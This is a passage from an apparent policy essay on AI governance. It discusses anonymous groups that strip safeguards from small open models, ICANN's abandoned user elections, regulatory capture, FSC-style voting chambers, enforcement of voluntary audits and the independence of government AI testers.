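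These methods work only if the community needs something that others can withhold. Suppose 40 people in 15 countries, who know each other only by nickname, remove the safeguards from a small model on their own gaming computers. They don't need a cloud company, a grant or a foundation. If Hugging Face closes their account, they can open another or share the files directly. A multistakeholder framework would do no better against this group than a treaty among states.

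Giving such communities a vote is harder still, because somebody has to decide who belongs to them. ICANN tried this in 2000, when it let internet users around the world elect five of its directors. About 34,000 people voted, a tiny fraction of those online. ICANN worried about the cost of the elections and about organised groups taking them over, and soon abandoned them. An open comment period on proposed tests would be less ambitious but more practical, since a volunteer could point out a mistake without proving that she represents anybody.

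### Capture and accountability

Critics fear that a framework that includes companies would end up serving the largest ones. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has warned against firms that use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep out competitors. Altman told the Security Council that common standards should not entrench established companies, but he had reason to say so whether or not he meant it. The danger exists even if everyone is honest, because an audit costing $2 million would hardly affect OpenAI but might force a university laboratory to give up its model.

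Exempting weaker models would protect most small developers, and governments could pay for testing the few still covered. Voting rules can also help small developers. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, divides its members into economic, social and environmental chambers. Each has a third of the votes, however many members it has, so timber companies cannot outvote the others by joining in large numbers. An AI standards body could have separate chambers for developers, security experts and user groups, and guarantee open-source developers a share of the developers' votes. Governments would still have to decide whether a dangerous model may be released, because they answer to the public if it does harm.

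Voluntary promises are also hard to enforce. Under the White House accord, each company hires its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason not to upset its client. But public promises can have some legal force. American law forbids companies to deceive consumers, and the FTC has opened an investigation into several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. A company that advertised independent audits and then ignored them might face legal action, even though its commitment was voluntary. An anonymous developer with no customers would have much less to fear.

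Government testers may not be fully independent either. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that staff at CAISI, since renamed CAISSI, have been reporting informally to a White House office. A foreign company could reasonably wonder whether politics had influenced a bad result, and an American rival might get a good result too easily. Open weights reduce this problem because testers in other countries can check CAISSI's results.
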